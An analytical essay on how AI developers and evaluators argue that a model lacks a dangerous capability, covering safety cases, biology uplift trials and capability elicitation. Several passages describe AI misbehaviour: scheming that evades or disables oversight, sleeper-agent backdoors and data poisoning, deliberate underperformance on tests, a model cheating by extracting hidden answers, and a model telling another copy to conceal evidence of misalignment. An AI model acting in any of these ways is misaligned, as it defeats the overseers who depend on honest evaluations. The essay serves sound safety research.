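The amount of data a model needs is only a rough guide to whether it is learning something new or showing what it could already do. The content of the examples matters more. One sentence can teach a shop's AI assistant that customers now have 45 days to return a shirt, which it couldn't have known before the shop decided it. But a model may need thousands of examples to learn an awkward answer format, even if it could already do the underlying task.

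One test is whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples. Suppose the shop's evaluator trains the model on 50 sums, and the model then gets 95% of other sums right, including much longer ones. The 50 answers don't contain the others, so the model probably had most of the skill already. If it improves only on those 50 sums, it has memorised them. However, a model could in principle learn a general method from a few good examples. To make that less likely, the evaluator could use examples that show only the format, with no arithmetic in them. If the model's arithmetic then improves, the examples can't have taught it the skill.

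Another test is to give the same training to a second model that is known to lack the capability. If the second model then does just as well, the training alone can explain the first model's success. If it stays far behind, the first model must already have had something that the second lacked. The models trained without text about dangerous biology, which were hard to teach the subject afterwards, could serve as the second model.

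A tester can also look for the capability before training by giving the model many attempts. Shojaee and colleagues cite research suggesting that reasoning training may add less than it seems to, because ordinary models catch up with reasoning models on established mathematics benchmarks when given the same number of tokens for repeated attempts. They found the same on the MATH-500 benchmark. If the original model occasionally produces correct answers, the training has mainly made them more frequent.

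But the gap was wider on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and wider still on those from 2025. The reasoning models may have gained an ability that shows on harder problems, or the older problems may have leaked into the training data and helped the ordinary models. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the newer problems weren't harder and favours the second explanation. On the Apple researchers' own puzzles, which avoid leaked competition answers, the reasoning models kept an advantage at medium difficulty. That looks more like an added capability, although more attempts might still have closed the gap.

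Some decisions don't depend on whether training revealed a skill or added it. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what gpt-oss could do after hostile training, and the danger would have been the same either way. The risk from a model that anyone can download depends on how much data, computing power and expertise it takes to bring the model to a dangerous level. The web-page assistant's users can't train the model, so a skill that appears only after weeks of training isn't available to them unless somebody steals the parameters. Its evaluator would do better to report what the training required and how well the model then performed, rather than just calling the capability "latent" or "absent".

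## Ruling out a harm because the model lacks something the harm needs

Suppose the web-page evaluator has fixed her test, tried better prompts and tools, and had a specialist team train the model, and still nobody has got a working exploit out of it. She reports that the assistant can't help anyone break into a customer's website. Her argument is:

1. Breaking into the website needs a buffer overflow exploit.
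2. The model can't write one.
3. So the model can't help anyone break in.

She tested only the second premise. The first is false, because attackers can also get into a website by guessing a weak password, or by sending the owner an email that tricks him into revealing a strong one. Her assistant writes excellent emails, so it could help with the second method.

One way to argue that a model can't cause a particular harm is to show that it lacks a capability the harm requires. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, and report that developers were then relying mainly on such arguments to show that their models couldn't cause a catastrophe.

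The first premise, "H needs C", is a claim about need that covers everyone who might cause the harm and every way they might do it. It is much wider than the claim that the shop's assistant never needs arithmetic, which a researcher could in principle settle by deleting the arithmetic from one model. No single experiment of that kind can settle the first premise, because it isn't about a single system, and one route to the harm that works without C refutes it.

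If the evaluator is 95% sure that the model lacks the skill but only 70% sure that the harm needs it, and the two questions are independent, the chance that both premises are true is 66.5%. More testing of the model can raise that chance to 70% at most. She would do better to ask a security specialist whether people can break into websites without the skill.

Even if both premises are true, they show only that the model can't bring about H by itself. Somebody who already has C may want the model's help with everything else. An argument about misuse therefore also needs the premise that the people who would misuse the model lack C and can't get it elsewhere.

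### Does a biological weapon need practised hands?

The first premise of the best-known argument of this form is that making a biological weapon needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and can't easily put into words. The second is that a language model that produces only text can't pass on such knowledge. The conclusion is that the model can't turn a novice into a weapon-maker. The second premise seems safe without testing, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first.

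Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies the history of weapons programmes, defends that premise in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The paper describes how the Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at a Russian institute and sent it to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. The factory received samples and extensive written protocols, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until a team of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the local equipment and conditions took three more years of experiments.

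On this account, some of what the designers knew was personal skill that they may not have been aware of, and some was spread across the team, so no single member had all of it. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* likewise says that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

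The Soviet case is good evidence that protocols weren't enough for that factory, but weaker evidence about what other groups would need, because the factory was trying to produce a particular weapon on an industrial scale. Its staff also gained part of the missing knowledge through their own experiments. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that a group can build up such knowledge over time, but thinks most covert programmes start with little expertise and are organised in ways that hinder learning.

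Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at the American think tank RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. He learned from the internet and worked through repeated problems by himself. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry harder than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

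Breivik's case is a counterexample to the claim that difficult technical work needs a teacher, but not to the claim that it needs hands-on knowledge, since he gained plenty of that by practising. It is also a single case that people study because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. The conversations about poliovirus show that models could put the right steps into words, but nobody in that study followed those steps in a laboratory.

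Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes the RAND view that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, and that much of what people call tacit breaks down into separate skills that a model might be able to describe. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this covers only one kind of tacit knowledge. Either side could make its position true by definition. If "tacit knowledge" means whatever a successful team had that its written protocol left out, then every success needed it. But there may be too little of it to stop anyone if the term covers only what nobody could ever describe. A testable version would be that people with no laboratory training can't complete certain steps within a certain time using only text and video.

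The premise could also be true and still offer little protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, the harm does need hands-on knowledge, but many people already have it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the testing organisation METR (2026). It was unknown whether a novice could use that sort of help to complete laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

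The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and their only training was in laboratory safety and, for four hours, in how to use a language model. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

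The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Far fewer did so than anyone had predicted.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

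With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed an effect of that size about 64% of the time. If models made no difference, it would have found no significant effect about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if models make no difference as it is if they double the odds.

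Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them, with an 85.5% probability that they helped. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

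This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't transform what such novices could do in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence of what the models could have done for someone better at using them. For example, four in ten of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

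### What the trial says about need

Nine people completed the core tasks without a teacher. The strongest version of the premise, that a novice needs an experienced scientist at her side, is therefore false for these tasks. The nine may still have needed hands-on knowledge and acquired it during the trial, because they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The failures of the other 144 participants don't show that the tasks need hands-on knowledge either, since they could have had other causes. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A novice who follows wrong instructions will fail even if she has the hands-on skills.

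The results for individual tasks support the same conclusion. Among participants with only the internet, 55% managed to grow cells, compared with 69% of those with models. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents, even though text can convey that information. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video can show how to handle cells, which text may well be unable to convey.

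A trial could test whether novices need hands-on teaching by giving all of them expert-checked instructions and giving half of them a few weeks with a skilled technician as well. If the technician made no difference, hands-on teaching wasn't what the novices lacked. If only the novices with a technician succeeded, the premise that they need such teaching would have much better support than it has now.

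The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they tested the steps separately. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that a biological agent isn't yet a weapon, and that each later stage requires different skills. This supports those who trust the barrier, because a harm with many stages has many places where an ingredient could be missing. Forecasters seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from models, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

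Nobody appears to have published such a repeat with the models of 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models give more accurate advice, including on choosing DNA fragments, which the 2025 models got wrong. That removes one known cause of failure, but finding out how many more novices would succeed without it would take another trial.

### What a model needs in order to scheme

The second premise did most of the work in the web-page case and the first in the biology case. With scheming, the first premise looks almost impossible to deny. Balesni and colleagues consider "scheming reasoning" a prerequisite for every harm that a scheming model could do. A model has this capability if, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, it can do both of the following:

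- realise that somebody with opposing goals oversees it and can affect whether it reaches its own goal;
- realise that it should play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and then carry this out.

A model that can't work out that deceiving its overseers would be useful can't do harm by deciding to deceive them. This premise is secure because it is nearly true by definition.

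Balesni and colleagues turn the chain of preconditions into a probability:

P(harm through scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the harm, if it schemes)

Invented values of 10%, 20% and 5% give a result of 0.1%. An evaluator can lower the result by showing that the model can't scheme, which reduces the first factor, or that it couldn't do serious damage even if it schemed, which reduces the third. Balesni and colleagues think any actual numbers would currently be badly calibrated, and offer the formula mainly as a way to organise the reasoning.

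The multiplication is correct even if the factors are related, because the second and third are each probabilities given that the earlier conditions hold. If evaluators instead multiply the results of separate tests, the answer can be wrong. Suppose a harm needs three skills and the evaluator gives the model a 10% chance of having each. If the skills are independent, the chance that it has all three is 0.1%. If a model with one of them always has the other two, the chance is 10%.

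To estimate whether a model can scheme, evaluators first have to work out which capabilities matter and how they depend on one another. Balesni and colleagues describe drawing these capabilities as a graph, testing each one with selected tasks and combining the results. They note that evaluators usually leave the graph implicit. The graph has to include every capability that could lead to the harm, and there is no agreed procedure for checking that it does.

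The formula covers only harm *through scheming*. A company with a hidden vulnerability in its software won't much care whether the model that wrote the code was scheming. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person, or another AI system, could fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities even if the model could never have come up with the plan itself. Researchers have already trained a "sleeper agent" model that inserts vulnerabilities under certain conditions.

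Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody has tampered with the model in this way, and a 25% chance that the resulting vulnerabilities would get past the company's checks. This route adds 0.5%, which makes the total about 0.6%. An evaluator who proves that the model can't scheme removes 0.1 percentage points and leaves five sixths of the risk.

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the second route. The developer could show that its security kept anyone from poisoning the training data, that the model couldn't cause the harm even after training on poisoned data, or that other safeguards would catch the attempt. Tests of scheming reasoning don't help show any of these.

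They also allow a narrower argument, that a model can't scheme in a particular setting because it can't write intermediate steps there. This argument assumes that the model needs those steps to scheme, which has been less safe to assume since GPT-6 Astra.

### Other routes and other suppliers

An evaluator who wants to rely on "H needs C" can put three questions to it:

1. What are the known routes to H? The list should include routes that people have taken and routes that specialists believe would work.
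2. Does each route need C? An attempt that failed without C is evidence of this only if everything else the attempt required was in place.
3. Could people, tools or other models supply C?

The web-page evaluator's premise fails at the second question because an attacker can use a stolen password without an exploit. Even if the harm did require an exploit, the premise might fail at the third question, because the attacker could write the exploit herself and use the assistant only for the email that delivers it.

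The third question matters most in biology, and its answer is changing. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments on producing proteins and a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. People chose the goal and set the limits, but they did not have to do the bench work by hand. The task was harmless, and the laboratory's owners had agreed to it. They could refuse an order that looked dangerous, but that barrier depends on their willingness to check orders, not on a model's inability to teach someone to use a pipette.

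Software can supply expertise too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language-model agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised biological design tools. Someone who can't use such a tool might therefore have an agent use it. Lee and colleagues tested only initial interactions and call for further testing of what agents can design.

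A model might also obtain what it lacks. People can sometimes infer an inability from how a model works, and Balesni and colleagues give the trivial case of GPT-2, an early language model that can't process audio. But they warn that this kind of argument gets harder to make as systems become more autonomous. An agent that can't process audio could install a transcription program if it has access to a computer and either has permission to install software or finds a way around not having it.

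| Missing ingredient | Is there a known route without it? | Who or what could supply it? | What the evaluator can still claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buffer overflow exploit, for breaking into a website | Yes, through passwords and deceptive emails | The attacker, or another model | The assistant won't provide this kind of exploit |
| Hands-on knowledge, for making a biological weapon | Specialists disagree about how much a weapon needs | Practice, videos, a skilled accomplice or a robotic laboratory | Models of mid-2025 didn't get most novices through the core tasks in eight weeks |
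| Scheming reasoning, for covert sabotage | Yes, if somebody tampers with the model's training | A person or another AI system that supplies the plan | The model won't come up with the plan itself |

Some premises of this kind are sound. The physics of every nuclear explosive requires fissile material, and advice can't replace it. An evaluator could safely say that a chatbot alone won't give anyone a nuclear bomb. But her claim would depend on governments guarding the material, and hardly at all on the information the chatbot can provide.

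Such a premise is harder to find when C is a skill, because people can learn skills, hire others who have them or build machines that replace them. The list of routes will also be incomplete, and the people who write it may have reasons to stop early. The evaluator can ask someone who wasn't involved to spend a fixed time looking for a route that avoids C. She can also publish the list with her conclusion, so that anyone who knows of another route can point it out.

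## How developers and evaluators argue that a capability is absent

The web-page evaluator now has a long run of failed exploits, a report from the specialists who trained the model and a list of other ways into a website. She still has to explain to her managers how this evidence supports the claim that the assistant can't write exploits, and where the argument might fail. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally introduce safety cases, in 1965.

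### From a risk to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument has to hold even without safeguards. Some of the researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and others at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and replaces it with narrower claims until one is narrow enough to test:

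1. The developer lists risk models. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the level of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
2. Nobody can test this on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. These are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, with a threshold score for each. The claim is now that the model doesn't get anyone past those thresholds.
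3. The developer defends the tasks and thresholds. Non-experts and apprentices can try the challenges with nothing but internet search, or specialists can estimate how they would do. This supports the claim that a score below the threshold means the risk model is of no concern.
4. The developer chooses the evaluation settings. In one, people work through the challenges by chatting with the model. In another, the model works as an agent, alone or with some help from the evaluator. The second setting matters because an attacker might build an agent that is more capable than he is.
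5. The developer reports the results, with evidence that the testers made no serious mistakes, that they got the best out of the model and that it wasn't underperforming deliberately.

Every step down in the argument depends on a side-claim. For example, a model's failure at capture-the-flag challenges is evidence that it can't attack power stations only if the challenges are a fair substitute for such attacks. Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to list "defeaters", the ways the argument could fail. Evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly. Some methods of attack are state secrets, so the list of risk models may omit them. A hostile government may have a private collection of vulnerabilities that is better for training the model than anything the evaluators have.

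Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models rather than every one, because an AI model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for AI models and people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had more trouble with a small river-crossing puzzle than with a very large one. A developer could check the assumption by testing a few of the harder attacks too.

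The template handles entirely new kinds of attack differently, because evaluators can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer promises to watch for such attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline if necessary, rather than claiming that the model can't carry one out. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might come too fast for this, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has let people download the model can't withdraw it.

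The template gives no evidence for some of its side-claims. One is that conventional and new attacks together cover all attacks, which is true by logic. Another is that a misleadingly low score has only two important causes, too little effort by testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. This could be false, and Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind. They also note that the template treats each claim as either true or false. If an argument needs eight claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. The model may be harmless even if one of them is false, but the developer then needs a different argument to show it.

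*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the same kind of argument with two useful additions: the model must remain incapable for as long as people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it, and there must be a margin of safety, which a developer can measure by testing easier versions of the task. A model that can't exploit an overflow even with most of the exploit already written is further from the skill than one that fails only on the last line. Readers can't see this difference if the evaluator reports only that both models failed.

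A large margin also protects the developer against future improvements in prompts and tools. But margins shrink as models improve. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds. *Safety Cases* predicts that inability arguments will stop working before models can automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, because a model that could do that would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

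### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For existing models, they list three such assumptions and consider whether a developer could justify each one.

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
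|---|---|---|
| The evaluators considered every relevant way of causing harm | Perhaps, if they can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task | Potentially, with enough knowledge of the field | Nobody knows how, because the model may not need the skills that the proxy tests |
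| The evaluators got the best out of the model | Perhaps, if they can train the model or remove its refusals and attackers can't | Nobody knows how, because there is no human attacker to compare with |

The second assumption is stricter than Goemans and colleagues' description of a proxy task, which requires only that scores on the task correlate with the real capability. Height correlates with success at basketball, but a coach who rejected every short player would miss some excellent ones. An evaluator can use a proxy to rule out a capability only if every model with that capability would pass it. If the proxy merely correlates with the capability, a failure only makes the capability less likely.

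Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for a developer who wants to predict that its next model will lack a capability. They think developers may be able to keep track of everything that makes models more capable, such as data and design changes. They don't think anyone can currently establish that warning signs must appear before the dangerous capability, or that there will be enough time between the two to react. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts, and developers can't yet be confident that they have thought of every way a future model could cause harm. The last two assumptions, that the proxy tasks for the warning signs are valid and that evaluators elicit them properly, are as hard to justify as they are for existing models.

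Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development if a developer's justifications are inadequate. By their own account, no developer can currently justify the assumptions about models that act on their own, so a strict version of the rule would stop every developer whose safety case depends on evaluations of that risk. The duty to publish the assumptions is easier to defend because it takes little effort and helps readers see which assumption to check first.

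### When results don't lead to the conclusion

Developers often publish the results and the conclusion without the argument that connects them. Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats but couldn't yet do so. It didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what score would have changed it. DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

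Stein-Perlman objects to missing reasoning and doesn't claim that the models were dangerous. He grants that DeepMind's cyberattack results were low enough to suggest safety. But a developer has more to explain when it rules out a capability despite a high score. Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, even though it reported that the model generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed.

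He also found signs that the companies weren't getting their models to perform as well as they could. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7, though METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous version. DeepMind at first gave its model one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

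Readers can seldom check any of this themselves. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out who the testers were, what access they had to the model and whether they had conflicts of interest.

A more recent example shows how weak the evidence for a true absence claim can be. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in important fields, including AI. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the model had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's own autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

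The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have given the same answer. Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If it had also questioned the employees who answered "unlikely", some of them might have changed to a higher answer.

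METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. But METR objected to inferring low risk from the claim that a model can't fully automate research, because research could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

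### Three judgements from 2026

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how one counts such attempts:

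| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Under Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, the evaluator should leave these attempts out, because a model that steals the answer isn't trying to solve the task. But that leaves METR with no data for several of its long tasks, and Harding and Sharadin warn that the verdict is weak if the remaining attempts cover too little. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

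The judgement therefore depends on other evidence. Other test scores that OpenAI had shared with METR, along with the long-term trend, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. METR inferred that, like them, it couldn't automate AI research. This inference is reasonable for a single model, but a developer can't keep repeating it. If each new model is only 20% better than the last, the tenth new model is more than six times as good as the one at the start. In November 2025, METR similarly described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, with an estimated time horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. The lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times that. The comparison is rough, but it shows that evaluators need to measure against a fixed threshold from time to time, as well as against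 the previous model.

METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post under their agreement and could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its safety framework. In September, it classified the model as Critical. In the August statement, OpenAI was saying that it had no adequate argument that the capability was absent, not that Astra had it. That is a good enough reason to add safeguards when a missed danger would be very harmful. But "cannot rule out" is compatible with a 2% chance and with a 60% chance. Readers would learn more if the developer also gave a rough probability or named the step of the argument that had failed.

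Once OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it could no longer use an inability argument for Astra's cyber risk. Any argument that the model is safe to use has to depend on safeguards, restricted access or how the model behaves.

Anthropic made the third kind of judgement, that a model has one capability but lacks a more serious one, in the June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons and models that could in effect replace rare experts. Anthropic called the judgement much less clear than those for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help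 well-resourced attackers.

The judgements that followed relied partly on comparison. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 hadn't reached CB-2 and assessed its chemical and biological risk as no greater than that of Mythos 5. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached CB-2 either, and it found the same for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic also used comparison to rule out automated AI research by Claude Sonnet 5, which did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

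Comparing a model with a stronger one is safer than comparing it with similar ones, as METR does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Mythos 5 lacks the CB-2 capabilities. If Opus 5 is no better than Mythos 5 at anything that a new weapon requires, the chance that Opus 5 lacks them is at least 80%. Small improvements can't accumulate unnoticed, because the comparison is always with a stronger model. But the developer has to compare the right skills, and somebody has to have tested the stronger model properly. If the unclear judgement about Mythos 5 was wrong, a weaker model may be over the threshold too. The developer would also need separate evidence for a successor that is better than Mythos 5.

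### How absence claims go out of date

In 2021, Barnes listed seven things that the largest language models probably could not do. She wanted people grading a model's answers to know what it could do, so that they could tell when it had performed below its ability. Five of the entries are specific enough to compare with later results.

| Probably beyond the largest models in 2021 | Later evidence |
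|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic with more than a few digits | GPT-6 Astra got 77% on competition mathematics without writing any steps, so this is probably out of date, although that test doesn't measure long sums directly |
| Conditional logic with more than a few steps | Out of date, since Astra got 100% on a set of causal reasoning problems without written steps |
| Keeping track of many conditions at once | Partly true without written steps, since Astra got 31% on sudoku, but GPT-5 Pro had already solved some sudoku with them |
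| Knowledge of obscure facts | Out of date in at least some fields, since o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties |
| Knowledge of events that were not in the training data | Still true of the model alone, but not of a model that can search the web |

The other two entries were reasoning about physical objects in unusual situations and distinguishing real wisdom from what only sounds wise. Nobody can check either one without first agreeing on a test.

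Barnes presented her list as a guess, and it was a sensible one for its time. A grader who still used it would excuse a wrong answer to a logic problem as inability when the model could have done better. The entry that has lasted best is true almost by definition, and even that one fails once the model has a search tool. The sudoku result also shows that an entry can be right or wrong depending on whether the model may write out its steps, which the list doesn't specify.

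A claim that a capability is absent can also become outdated within months. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, averaged 16. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts, and in May a newer version did so in six out of ten. The improvement from April to May could be luck. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, a gap that large would appear in about 26% of such comparisons. But the three successes in April refuted any claim that language models couldn't finish the attack.

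They didn't refute the claim that *Opus 4.6* couldn't finish it. A claim about a single version lasts longer than a claim about "language models", which any new model can make false. It can still become false when people find better ways of using the same model. Barnett and Thiergart recount, for example, that new scaffolding greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows. The claim may also become false because somebody connects the model to a new tool or gains access to its parameters.

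The assumptions behind an argument can also become outdated. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the leading models could deliberately underperform on tests. In its 2026 evaluation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. These findings don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol underperformed on purpose, but a developer who uses the template today has to test for deliberate underperformance instead of relying on the 2024 judgement.

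Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was partly right. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer claimed that its leading models couldn't help make known biological weapons, and OpenAI no longer claimed that Astra was below Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic could still argue that its models fell short of CB-2, but OpenAI had no cybersecurity level above Critical that it could argue Astra fell short of. METR has also widened its approach. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence on whether their internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI is speeding up their own research.

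*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that engineers in industries that use safety cases maintain them from the start of development until the system goes out of service. A claim that a capability is absent needs similar upkeep, so the developer should state when it will repeat the tests and which events would make it repeat them sooner.

### An absence claim in full

The web-page evaluator can now write a claim that other people could check. The example below and its figures are invented. It would help a company decide whether attackers could rely on the assistant for this kind of work, but it would not reassure a company that expects a million requests for exploits, because a success rate below 1% could still mean thousands of successes. There is no formula for the expiry date, but three months is easier to defend than twelve after a year in which models went from completing half of a simulated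 attack to completing all of it between February and April.

> As of 7 October 2026, version 3.2 of the model behind the web-page assistant writes a working exploit for a known buffer overflow in fewer than 1% of attempts, under the conditions below. The claim covers C programs of up to 2,000 lines, each with one overflow whose location is in the prompt. It doesn't cover finding overflows, longer programs or other ways into a website, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails. In each attempt, the model had two hours, a compiler, a debugger and a copy of the program to run. It had no internet access, and neither does the released assistant. Two security specialists spent four weeks improving the prompts and the surrounding software, using separate practice programs. They worked with a copy of the model that didn't refuse such requests, and trained it further on 400 solved examples. The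 same training restored the skill in a second model that could write exploits but had learned to hide it. The trained copy failed all 1,200 attempts, ten on each of 120 new programs, while a reference model that can write exploits succeeded in 70% of its attempts on the same programs. The reference model's results on the same program had a correlation of 0.2, so the 1,200 failures count as about 430 independent ones, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.7% on the success rate. The claim assumes that the test programs are at least as easy to exploit as the ones attackers care about, that users can't retrain the model or obtain its parameters, that their tools are no better than the specialists' and that the model wasn't holding back in a way that training failed to reveal. An outside reviewer has checked the first two assumptions, but the company can't fully justify the last two. The claim expires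 on 31 December 2026, or sooner if the company changes the model or its tools, if the parameters leak, if somebody publishes a method that gets much better results from a similar model, or if anyone reports a working exploit from the assistant.
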